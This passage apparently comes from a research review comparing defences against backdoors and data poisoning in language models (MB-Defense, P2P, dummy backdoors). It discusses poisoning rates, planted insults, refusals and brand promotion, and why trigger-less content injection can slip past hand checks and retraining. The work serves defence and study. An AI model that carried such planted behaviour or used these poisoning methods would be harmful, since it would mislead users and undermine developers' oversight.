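This is hard to reconcile with MB-Defense, whose planted nonsense resembles neither insults nor refusals. The methods differ in the number of triggers, the loss and the amount of poison. Any of these differences could explain why the other method needs the planted behaviour to have the same aim as the attacker's, while MB-Defense seems not to. Neither paper tests the other's method. Until someone does, a developer who suspects a particular behaviour would do better to plant that behaviour than to rely on nonsense.

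In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave the planted backdoor in the model. They add a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the training examples and give those examples new labels. After training, they add the same harmless trigger to every input, so the model answers with the new labels. On a film-review task with Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rates of six attacks from nearly 100% to between 4% and 11% without reducing accuracy. But the protection would presumably be lost if someone downloaded the model and ran it without adding the trigger.

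### Smaller budgets and poison without a trigger

Kim and Lee tested MB-Defense only against an attacker who had poisoned 20% of the data. They also tried 10%, but only to measure how well the attack worked, and two of the four toxic attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded less than 13% of the time at that level. At 1%, the attacker would have 520 examples against the developer's 2,080. A weaker backdoor might be easier to remove, but the model might also learn it separately from the developer's backdoors, allowing it to survive. The dummy backdoor worked against 200 poisoned examples among about 20,000 clean ones, so a poisoning rate of 1% does not seem to prevent this kind of defence from working, at least when the developer's backdoor has the same aim as the attacker's.

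Content injection without a trigger is a harder case. The second stage of MB-Defense trains the model to ignore something odd in the prompt, but a user who asks a poisoned model for a poem or a kettle recommendation has written an ordinary prompt, so R has nothing to act on. Only the clean fine-tuning part of the loss could help, and the 128 examples may include few or none on the poisoned task. The same applies to refusals planted without a trigger.

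The hand check is also less reliable for this kind of poison. A person would spot an insult or a pointless refusal among 128 examples, but would probably accept a fluent answer that mentions a company. If 1% of a dataset promotes a brand, a random 128 examples will contain one or two of those answers on average. If the checker misses them, the second stage would train the model to keep promoting the brand.

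The idea might still work in another form. A developer could plant an invented brand in a model's answers on one task without a trigger, train the model to drop it, and measure whether the attacker's brand also becomes less common. None of these studies included this test. The poisoned datasets from AutoPoison and PoisonForge would suit it, and the results could be compared with those from clean fine-tuning on the same number of examples.
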